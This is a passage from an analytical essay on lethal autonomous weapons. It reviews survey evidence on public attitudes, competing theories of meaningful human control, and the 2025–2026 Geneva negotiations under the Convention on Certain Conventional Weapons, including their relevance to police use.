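Horowitz also rightly noted that few people have thought much about autonomous weapons, and that a pacifist who rejects them in answer to a plain question may be objecting to weapons rather than autonomy. Carpenter's remedy is to let people explain their answers in their own words. When she did this, most supporters of the weapons said they wanted to protect their own forces, while opponents tended to give moral reasons. She accepts that wanting to protect civilians is also a moral reason. An experiment that varies the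 danger to civilians should therefore reveal more about conscience than one that varies military advantage.

### A pilot or a program

*Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) reports an experiment of this kind, run in June 2022 with 999 American adults. Participants read that a UN-backed force fighting Boko Haram in Nigeria had found a suspected training camp in a village. The commander could send either a drone whose pilot would choose what to hit or one whose computer program would choose. Neither drone put soldiers at risk, and a pacifist would have equal reason to object to both, so the choice isolates attitudes to autonomy better than the earlier polls did.

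Participants in different groups read different things about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents:

| Risk of misidentifying civilians | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| No comparison given | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Somewhat lower for the autonomous drone | about 61% |
| Much lower for the autonomous drone | about 66% |

Rosendorf and colleagues report the 7 per cent figure directly. The other percentages are estimates based on their odds ratios. The odds are the number of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the number who chose the piloted one, and they were about ten times as high when the risk was somewhat lower as when it was equal.

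When the two drones were equally accurate, nearly nine in ten people preferred the one with a pilot. This doesn't show how strong their preference was, because even a faint one would be enough to decide between equally accurate drones. For about half of the participants, a modest reduction in risk to civilians outweighed the preference. A further reduction made no significant difference, and about a third of people still chose the pilot. They may believe that a person must decide whatever the result, or they may not have believed the figures.

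People's guesses about the risk of misidentification help explain the 7 per cent. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, participants put this risk at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. Those who thought the autonomous drone was safer were more likely to choose it. This fits the suggestion in *Morally Opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2020) that public attitudes may stem as much from doubts about whether the weapons will work as from moral qualms.

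The pattern seems to hold outside the United States. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a later experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks affected people similarly in all four countries. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

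### Error, blame and dignity

Most people in the 2022 experiment who chose the pilot without seeing any figures explained that a person would make fewer mistakes. But every participant had just learned from the scenario that the strike might kill misidentified civilians, which must have made them think about mistakes. In a 2020 Ipsos survey, 66 per cent of those who opposed autonomous weapons agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line", 53 per cent agreed that they would be unaccountable, and 42 per cent worried about technical failures. Agreeing with a moral statement is easier than thinking of one, so neither result shows for certain which reason matters most.

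Accountability affected people's choices less than many lawyers might expect. Telling some participants that officers would answer for any unlawful deaths did not make them more willing to use the autonomous drone. In another survey, of 1,037 Americans, Rosendorf and colleagues found that 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone, but these respondents were no less likely than the others to choose it.

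The evidence on dignity is mixed. A month after the experiment, the researchers asked participants whether even terrorists deserve dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an automatic execution machine would violate a prisoner's dignity more than existing methods do. People who scored high on these questions were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. However, anyone who thinks only humans should kill humans will prefer a pilot, so explaining the choice by these scores is partly circular.

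When the researchers asked the 1,037 Americans directly, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between being killed by an autonomous drone and by a piloted one. This counts against Sparrow's argument from convention, which depends on people regarding death by robot as degrading. But 41 per cent thought that killing by a computer program was less ethical. Many people evidently feel something is wrong with it without thinking it degrades the victim. This is roughly the position of Purves and his co-authors, who think the wrong lies in the killer.

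Some participants mentioned compassion. "Humans have compassion, computers don't," one wrote. Another expected the autonomous drone to kill more innocent civilians because a human pilot could make a moral choice not to fire. That participant, like Human Rights Watch, saw compassion as a way to prevent mistakes rather than to spare lawful targets. The survey also asked which drone would show more restraint in using force, but the answers did not significantly predict which drone people chose. That analysis covered only about 160 people, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

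### Nine countries in 2026

People seem more accepting of a weapon when they rate it by itself. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 9,000 internet users, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, conducted between January and March 2026. (Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country experiment on machine advice was a different study.) Everyone rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three of the uses involved lethal force, and the six differed in how much the machine did on its own.

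The table shows the average of the nine countries' mean ratings:

| Role of the machine | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Supports decisions | Finds supply routes in satellite images: 5.27 | Identifies targets for future air strikes: 5.05 |
| Advises a person during combat | Recommends evacuation routes: 5.15 | Suggests attacks: 4.92 |
| Acts by itself | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications: 5.10 | Detects and destroys enemy units: 4.51 |

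Lethal uses scored 0.35 points lower on average than non-lethal ones. Going from decision support to full autonomy lowered the rating by 0.17 points for non-lethal uses, but by 0.54 for lethal ones. People therefore seem fairly relaxed about autonomy in non-lethal uses and about AI that supports lethal decisions, but less so about AI that kills autonomously. The autonomous weapon was the least popular use in every country.

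These differences cannot be attributed to any single factor, because the six uses vary in several ways. For instance, the autonomous weapon was a "defence system", and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an attacking weapon would have met more opposition. The defence system's average rating ranged from 3.89 in the United Kingdom to 5.06 in Taiwan, and only the British average fell below 4, the scale's midpoint.

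In France, 326 of the 1,000 respondents did not rate the autonomous weapon, compared with 97 in China. People with strong moral objections to autonomous weapons were more likely to leave all six uses unrated, so the average ratings may make the public look more accepting than it is.

The same respondents also rated their agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. National averages ranged from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany, out of 7. Yet Germans gave a weapon that kills "without human intervention" an average rating of 4.15, which is slightly favourable. Some may have pictured it shooting at missiles or tanks, and others may have felt that switching it on was enough control. It is also easy to agree with a principle before considering a case it forbids. The German results could be cited accurately both for and against such weapons.

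Jungherr and colleagues found that belief in AI's benefits to society predicted people's ratings far better than moral opposition to autonomous weapons did. Respondents who were one standard deviation above average in expecting benefits, such as economic growth, rated the autonomous weapon about 0.74 points higher. Those one standard deviation above average in moral opposition rated it only 0.17 points lower, and moral opposition made almost no difference to the average rating of all six uses. People more willing to accept military force in general also gave higher ratings. Surprisingly, so did those who saw more risks in AI, perhaps because they feared that other countries would use it first.

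These are correlations, and liking AI may not cause people to like armed AI. But they suggest that a good part of what pollsters record is how people feel about technology in general. If someone warms to autonomous weapons because they find a chatbot useful, or opposes them because they dislike chatbots, it is hard to call that opinion a dictate of conscience.

The wording of a survey question can affect the results more than changes in public opinion do. In 2017, 34 per cent of Americans told Ipsos that they favoured autonomous weapons. In 2022, only 7 per cent chose an autonomous drone over a piloted one, but about 61 per cent did so among those who read that the autonomous one was somewhat more accurate. In 2026, the average American rating was 4.31 out of 7. Opinion may have shifted over those nine years, but the 7 and 61 per cent figures were collected over the same three days. Much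 of the public seems to think that a person should decide unless the machine is better at sparing civilians. Surveys can show that people hold this view, but tests are needed to establish whether the machine is better.

### Soldiers and the people under the drones

In Carpenter's 2013 poll, 73 per cent of active-duty personnel opposed autonomous weapons, even though such weapons could keep them out of danger. Human Rights Watch stresses that these people know war at first hand. However, only about one American adult in 175 was on active duty at the time, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include five or six of them. YouGov, which ran the poll, may have recruited more, but probably not enough for a reliable percentage.

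The finding that Israeli personnel trusted human officers more than software is firmer evidence of caution among professionals. But they were judging a source of advice, and a soldier who distrusts targeting software might still want an autonomous gun to guard his base. Soldiers' views may also reflect their own interests. A pilot may doubt that a machine can do her job because she knows how hard the job is, or because she worries about losing it.

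All these questions were about war, so they are a poor guide to what people would accept from the police. An American who approves of an autonomous drone over a Nigerian village may feel differently about one over her own street, where she could be the person it misidentifies. Police officers might object for the same reasons as pilots, or they might welcome a machine that can enter a building before them.

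The nine-country survey left out places with active fighting, including Ukraine. People there have the most at stake, and experience might shift their opinions either way. Someone in Kherson who has hidden from a Russian drone pilot may not find a human operator reassuring, and may also want Ukraine to have any weapon that stops the drones. If the wrong of being killed by a machine depends on what people take as an insult, as Sparrow suggests, the views of the people these machines might kill should count at least as much as those of Americans choosing a drone to use in a foreign village.

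## What meaningful human control requires, in theory and in agreed texts

In the nine-country survey, respondents agreed on average that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. But "human control" can mean that a person fires the weapon, that a person can stop it, or that someone tested it carefully long before it was used.

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to search abandoned farmland for an hour. The drone uses software to detect enemy uniforms and attacks the people wearing them. She has good evidence that all civilians have left. After forty minutes the drone finds a soldier, who sees it, throws down his rifle and raises both hands. He is now hors de combat, so killing him would be unlawful. Theories of human control disagree about whether a person has to notice his surrender and, if so, who.

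### Deciding at launch or in minute forty

Article 36, the British organisation that promoted the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, set three requirements for it. The people planning an attack need enough information about the target, the area and the weapon's likely effects. A person must take a positive step to start the attack, and the people responsible must be accountable for what happens. In a 2016 briefing paper, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes added that the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that a person must be able to act in time, including by stopping an attack that is going wrong.

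Suppose a commander launches a drone on an hour-long mission with good information, but that information is out of date by minute forty, when the drone detects a soldier. Whether she still controls the attack depends on what counts as one attack. Her decision at launch covers the soldier if the whole hour is a single attack, but she has to decide again if each shot is a separate one. Roff and Moyes want people to control individual attacks, because otherwise armies could stretch one "attack" over more and more time and territory. They do not specify when one attack becomes two.

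Suppose each minute brings a 0.5 per cent chance of a change the commander needs to know about, such as a surrender or a family coming home. The chance that at least one such change has happened is about 5 per cent after ten minutes, 18 per cent after forty and 26 per cent after an hour. Shortening the mission reduces this risk but does not eliminate it.

If the commander can see the drone's video and call it off, she can still use all three human capacities. She can recognise the surrender, notice something no programmer expected, or spare a man she could lawfully kill. If she has a stop button but no video, the button is of little use to the soldier, because she can't see the surrender that would give her a reason to press it.

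### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a theory of meaningful human control that does not require anyone to be watching the system. They applied John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of how people control their own actions to systems made up of people and machines. Such a system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

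*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The commander's reason for attacking the soldier is that he is an enemy who is still fighting. That reason ends when he surrenders, so a drone that tracks her reasons will hold its fire. If it shoots him, it was not under her control, even if it followed its program exactly. A drone that recognises his raised hands and flies on meets the condition without anyone's help. But the same drone may not recognise that he has stopped fighting if he is trapped under rubble and can only nod towards his rifle.

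*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Suppose the engineers know that the software often misses raised hands in dusty air, and the commander knows that the farmland is dusty. Nobody knows both facts, so nobody can see that the drone is likely to kill people who surrender. Briefing the commander on the software's flaw would have solved the problem.

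This theory lets a machine take over common sense and intention-reading, provided it does both well. It is harder to see how this could preserve compassion, because compassion often gives people a reason they did not have until they saw someone. If the commander had seen a soldier bathing, she might have wanted to spare him, but when she launched the drone she had no such wish for it to track.

### A different level of control for each weapon

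Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, argue that no single level of control suits every weapon. They use a scale adapted from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person chooses the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software chooses the target and a person must approve it.
4. Software chooses the target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
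5. Software chooses the target and attacks without anyone's involvement.

Rules would then state the level of control each kind of weapon needs in each setting. A high level would be the default, and states would have to agree on any exceptions. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles is an obvious candidate for level 4. Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person involved so that someone can stop a malfunctioning weapon, someone is accountable, and a moral agent makes the decision to kill.

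The drone over the farmland is at level 5, so their default would rule it out. A person who had to approve each target would look at the soldier and probably see his hands. A veto protects him less. Suppose one operator supervises six drones, each of which finds a target every two minutes, and has ten seconds to veto each attack. A new target appears every 20 seconds on average, and sometimes two appear together. Automation bias is also more dangerous at level 4 than at level 3, because at level 4 an operator who does nothing lets the attack go ahead.

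The graded model can require all three capacities where civilians or surrendering soldiers are likely to be present, and omit them where they would make little difference. But someone still needs the common sense to notice when the setting has changed, because an automatic gun that is acceptable on the open sea may not be once a refugee boat comes near.

### Testing the weapon beforehand

The engineer Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, doubts that human supervision of a fast weapon always helps much. In 2019 she proposed *meaningful human certification* as an alternative to meaningful human control. People would approve the target in advance, and would certify the weapon only if rigorous tests showed that it performed better than people in similar conditions. Heller's test is similar but requires only that the weapon perform as well as soldiers.

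To certify the drone, testers would have to stage surrenders. Suppose soldiers wrongly shoot one in every 100 enemies who surrender. If the drone got through 299 staged surrenders without a mistake, the testers could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate was lower than the soldiers', because a drone no better than the soldiers would do this only about one time in twenty. An army could easily run 299 trials, but the result would apply only to surrenders like the staged ones, which probably wouldn't include that of the man nodding under the rubble.

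It is also unclear what approving the target means. A planner can approve an attack on a particular bridge weeks beforehand, but she can approve an attack on soldiers only as a class, and a soldier may surrender and leave that class before the weapon reaches him. Certification therefore suits a weapon sent to a known building much better than one that searches for people.

The philosopher Kate Devitt, who writes of "meaningful human command", suggests that a commander could set out her decisions in an *advance control directive*. This is modelled on the advance care directive in medicine, in which a patient records which treatments she would accept if she became unable to decide. The commander might write that a drone must never fire at anyone with raised hands, but must instead circle and call for help. She might add, out of compassion, that it must spare anyone carrying a wounded comrade.

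A directive of this kind makes the commander think about surrender before the mission, which is an advantage over just pressing a button. But when a patient's directive doesn't cover her situation, a doctor or a relative can work out what she would have wanted, whereas the drone over the farmland would have to work out for itself what the commander would have wanted.

Certification and directives both rely on human common sense and compassion before the mission, when people have time to think. Forty minutes into the mission, they protect a soldier only in situations that somebody foresaw. Accounts that require a person to keep watching protect him better, provided the radio link works and that person is paying attention.

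### The American rule

The United States has long avoided the phrase "meaningful human control". The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The version of 25 January 2023, which Sari (2026) cites, replaced the original policy of 2012.

American officials told other governments in 2018 that "appropriate" was a flexible word because the right level of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgement does not have to mean manual control. The directive also requires that a weapon complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended and, if it cannot, stop or ask for further instructions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them.

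The drone's commander could meet this standard by thinking carefully before launch. She limited the drone to an hour and a particular piece of land, and in minute forty it is still within both limits. The law of war forbids her to use a drone that she knows will kill people who surrender, but the directive does not require anyone to see the soldier before the drone fires.

### The Red Cross proposal

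The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would not allow this mission. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) repeats the ICRC's call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would cover any such weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the treaty against anti-personnel mines.

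The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of unlawfully killing civilians or fighters who are wounded or surrendering. It also cites the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. An army that sends out a machine unable to recognise surrender comes close to fighting on that basis, whatever its commander intends.

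Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are *military by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This limit reduces the need for common sense after launch because it excludes the objects whose status is most likely to change. A civilian bus, for example, is a lawful target while it is carrying troops, but it may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time a weapon finds it.

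The ICRC's proposed limit would protect the soldier on the farmland without depending on anyone's attention or on how well software recognises gestures. It would not remove the problem of surrender completely, because a drone that recognises only tanks may still attack one whose crew is waving a white flag from the turret. An army would also have to give up any weapon that might one day recognise such gestures better than a person does. Heller would object to that, since he thinks such a weapon could save lives.

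### The Geneva draft of December 2025

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. From 2024 to 2026 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE on LAWS), chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted elements of a possible agreement without settling whether it would be binding. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contains the wording the group had provisionally agreed on.

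The draft covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a person set the parameters of the targets. It therefore covers the drone on the farmland, although the commander chose the uniforms and the area. Heller may be right that the commander has decided whom to kill, but that decision does not make the drone any less autonomous under this definition.

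One clause prohibits using an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. This may be the most useful clause for the surrendering soldier. The commander can foresee that somebody in the area might surrender. If she also knows that the drone cannot recognise a surrender, she can anticipate an unlawful killing but cannot prevent it, so the clause arguably prohibits her from launching the drone.

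The clause on human judgement is less demanding than it sounds, because it describes "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as needed to ensure that the weapon's use and effects comply with international law. This is the instrumental reason for wanting human judgement, as a means of obeying the law. The wording does not support the view that killing without a human decision is wrong even when it is lawful.

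The draft then lists five measures that states "should" take:

- *Chain of command.* A person must assess the legal obligations, particularly as regards the effects of the weapon's identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The clause does not fix a time for this, so an assessment before launch could be enough.
- *Limits on the operation.* People must be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by restricting its types of targets, how long and over what area it operates, and how many attacks it makes. An hour over empty farmland would be easy to defend under this clause.
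- *Mission parameters.* The weapon must not be able to change these significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. This would stop a drone from teaching itself that farm workers are soldiers.
- *Deactivation.* People must be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it must be able to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a timer that brings the drone down after an hour would be sufficient, and nobody would need the power to stop it in minute forty.
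- *Perimeter and targets.* The weapon must stay within a defined area and attack only "military objects". Read literally, this would exclude soldiers, because a person is not an object. But if the states had meant to ban weapons that target people, they would surely have written it more plainly.

The draft also calls for legal reviews, realistic tests, training, and measures against data bias and automation bias. States and individuals cannot transfer their responsibility to machines.

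The draft never mentions compassion. It repeats the Martens Clause, with its "principles of humanity", and its clause on the chain of command includes the phrase "due regard for ethical considerations". An officer could read that phrase as a reason to spare a lawful target, but she could also comply by briefly considering ethics and then ordering the attack. The Human Rights Committee's comment on the right to life does mention compassion.

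Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported that the chair had also moved the clause on human judgement from a part of the draft about existing law to one about obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move suggests that the requirement adds something to existing law. Some observers at the talks complained that the draft recommended legal reviews, tests and training instead of requiring them. Others disliked the word "significantly" in the clause on mission parameters, which lets the weapon make smaller changes by itself.

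### What changed by September 2026

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On the second day, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), paragraph 36 then still mentioned ethical considerations and limits on the types of target and the number of attacks, and still allowed only a person to change the weapon's targets and mission parameters. But the ICRC's August paper noted that a restriction to objects that are military by nature had already been removed.

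Much of that week's argument was about word order, including the chair's proposal to replace "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript, records Israel's delegate welcoming the change because the old phrase suggested continuous human control while the weapon operates. In Israel's view, people might exercise judgement when designing the weapon, planning its mission and deciding to activate it. Britain added that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army uses.

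Bangladesh worried that the new wording, under which people exercise control "directly or indirectly", could make human involvement remote or merely procedural. Another proposal would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement the whole time the weapon was operating. Singapore objected that this was impossible for air defence, where missiles arrive within seconds. It was right about air defence, but a drone that searches for an hour leaves people plenty of time to act. Amoroso and Tamburrini's model could have covered both cases, with a weaker rule for guns that shoot down missiles and a stronger one for weapons that search for people.

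States adopted the report by consensus on the evening of 4 September. A week later, at a meeting to prepare the review conference, delegates described what it contained and what it lacked. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript, shows these differences from the December draft:

| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
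| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", exercised directly or indirectly |
| Law to be obeyed | International law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Missing, according to Panama |
| Weapons that change their own mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | Limits missing, according to France |
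| Modified weapons | Legal review of important modifications | Missing, according to France |

Austria said that a few delegations had demanded changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Belgium had already warned in March against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree", according to WILPF. But the United States thought the paragraphs on control and human judgement were a critical advance, and Italy pointed out that the text still contained measures to put both ideas into practice.

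The loss of the ethical clause matters most for compassion. The clause was weak, but it was the only one of the measures on human control that called for commanders to consider more than the law. Without it, a commander could follow every remaining measure and never think about sparing anyone.

The definition also changed to exclude some weapons sent against a "specific group of targets". The chair explained, in a statement the United Nations transcribed, that this means a group the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. If the attackers name only a category and the weapon determines which objects belong to it, the weapon still counts as autonomous. The definition therefore covers the drone looking for any enemy uniform on the farmland, but it may not cover the same drone when sent after one platoon that scouts have found.

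Ireland saw a loophole here. Its delegate had said in an earlier debate, which the United Nations also transcribed, that the operator's assessment of a target or group degrades the longer the weapon operates. A soldier from the platoon could surrender after forty minutes, just as any other soldier could. IHL would still protect him, but the extra measures on human control might not apply to the drone.

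### Turkey's reservation

Hours before the adoption, Turkey put its reading of the text on record. It said that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It understood the word "must" in the text to reflect only duties that each state already has, and noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I. It added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

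Turkey also said that paragraph 36(d) did not prevent a weapon from acting by itself within mission parameters that a person had authorised. France's complaint a week later suggests that, before the final vote, states weakened or deleted the limits on changing those parameters.

The ICRC partly agrees with Turkey. It told the group that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon, and that the duty to control a weapon's *effects* in each attack is not a new rule. But it concluded from this that practical measures, such as limits on time and area, are already the minimum any user needs, and that states therefore cannot treat them as optional. Canada disagreed and said the measures were not cumulative obligations.

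Governments can therefore agree on the words "control and human judgment" while one thinks that a commander has done enough once she launches the drone and another thinks that she may not launch it unless she can prevent it from killing people who surrender. The second reading fits IHL better, since a commander who cannot stop the drone from shooting people who surrender hardly controls its effects. But Turkey, and any state that agrees with it, can cite the reservation in response.

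### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's members hold a review conference every five years, and this one was the campaigners' best chance of starting treaty negotiations. More than 70 states, 66 of them members of the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol within one year (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

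Governments had stated their positions in September. Austria, South Africa and Switzerland wanted negotiations, and Switzerland was open to combining binding and non-binding rules. Panama doubted that more talks without a negotiating mandate were worth the cost, and suggested cutting such talks to five days a year. France was willing to negotiate but would accept a compromise. India wanted more time for deliberation. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States favoured a mandate of several years, with more meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

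The conference met from 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The Swiss broadcaster RTS reported that most states supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

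The experts now have two more years to develop the instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding treaty was still open, A News reported. The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that the month before, in a General Assembly committee, 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations.

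The change from "negotiate" to "develop" may matter less than the campaigners fear, because the consensus rule would let the United States or Russia block a treaty at the end of a negotiation as easily as at the start. A group of willing states could make a treaty outside the convention, as others did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty could set stronger rules on human control, including the ICRC's proposed ban, but the main military powers would probably not join. South Africa, South Korea and India argued against splitting the talks between forums.

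For now, armies have no new obligations. Existing international humanitarian law forbids commanders to kill soldiers who surrender, but governments still disagree about how much commanders must do to prevent their drones from killing them.

### Police weapons

Whatever the experts develop by 2028 will probably not govern the police. The convention applies to armed conflict, and a 2001 amendment expressly excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. A weapon that a treaty bans in war may also remain lawful for police use. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, forbids tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it to control riots.

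The Geneva text has also moved further from policing. Bangladesh and Panama defended the reference to "international law" because it could include human rights law. The United States, Britain and Canada preferred to limit the clause to the law that applies in armed conflict, and Israel wanted to mention only international humanitarian law. The limit is understandable in a treaty about war, but it leaves critics of police weapons without a useful precedent.

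The ICRC warned that if armies develop autonomous weapons that target people, police forces may use them too, which would probably be incompatible with human rights law. The UN human rights office raised a similar concern about criminal organisations, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The ICRC's proposed ban covers the development of such weapons as well as their use. If manufacturers could not develop them for armies, police forces would find them much harder to buy.

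Without such a ban, human rights law and domestic rules have to set the limits, and they call for a different kind of control. Suppose police send an armed drone to search a warehouse for a robber who has shot a guard. After forty minutes, it finds a man holding a pistol. To justify shooting him, somebody has to decide that he is about to kill and that nothing short of shooting him will stop him. Careful testing and a detailed directive would not be enough, because nobody could have made that decision when the search began. In Amoroso and Tamburrini's terms, a person would have to choose or at least approve the target, with enough time to look at him and try talking to him first. The wording that states accepted in Geneva, which lets people exercise control indirectly, would be too weak for this case even if it applied to the police.
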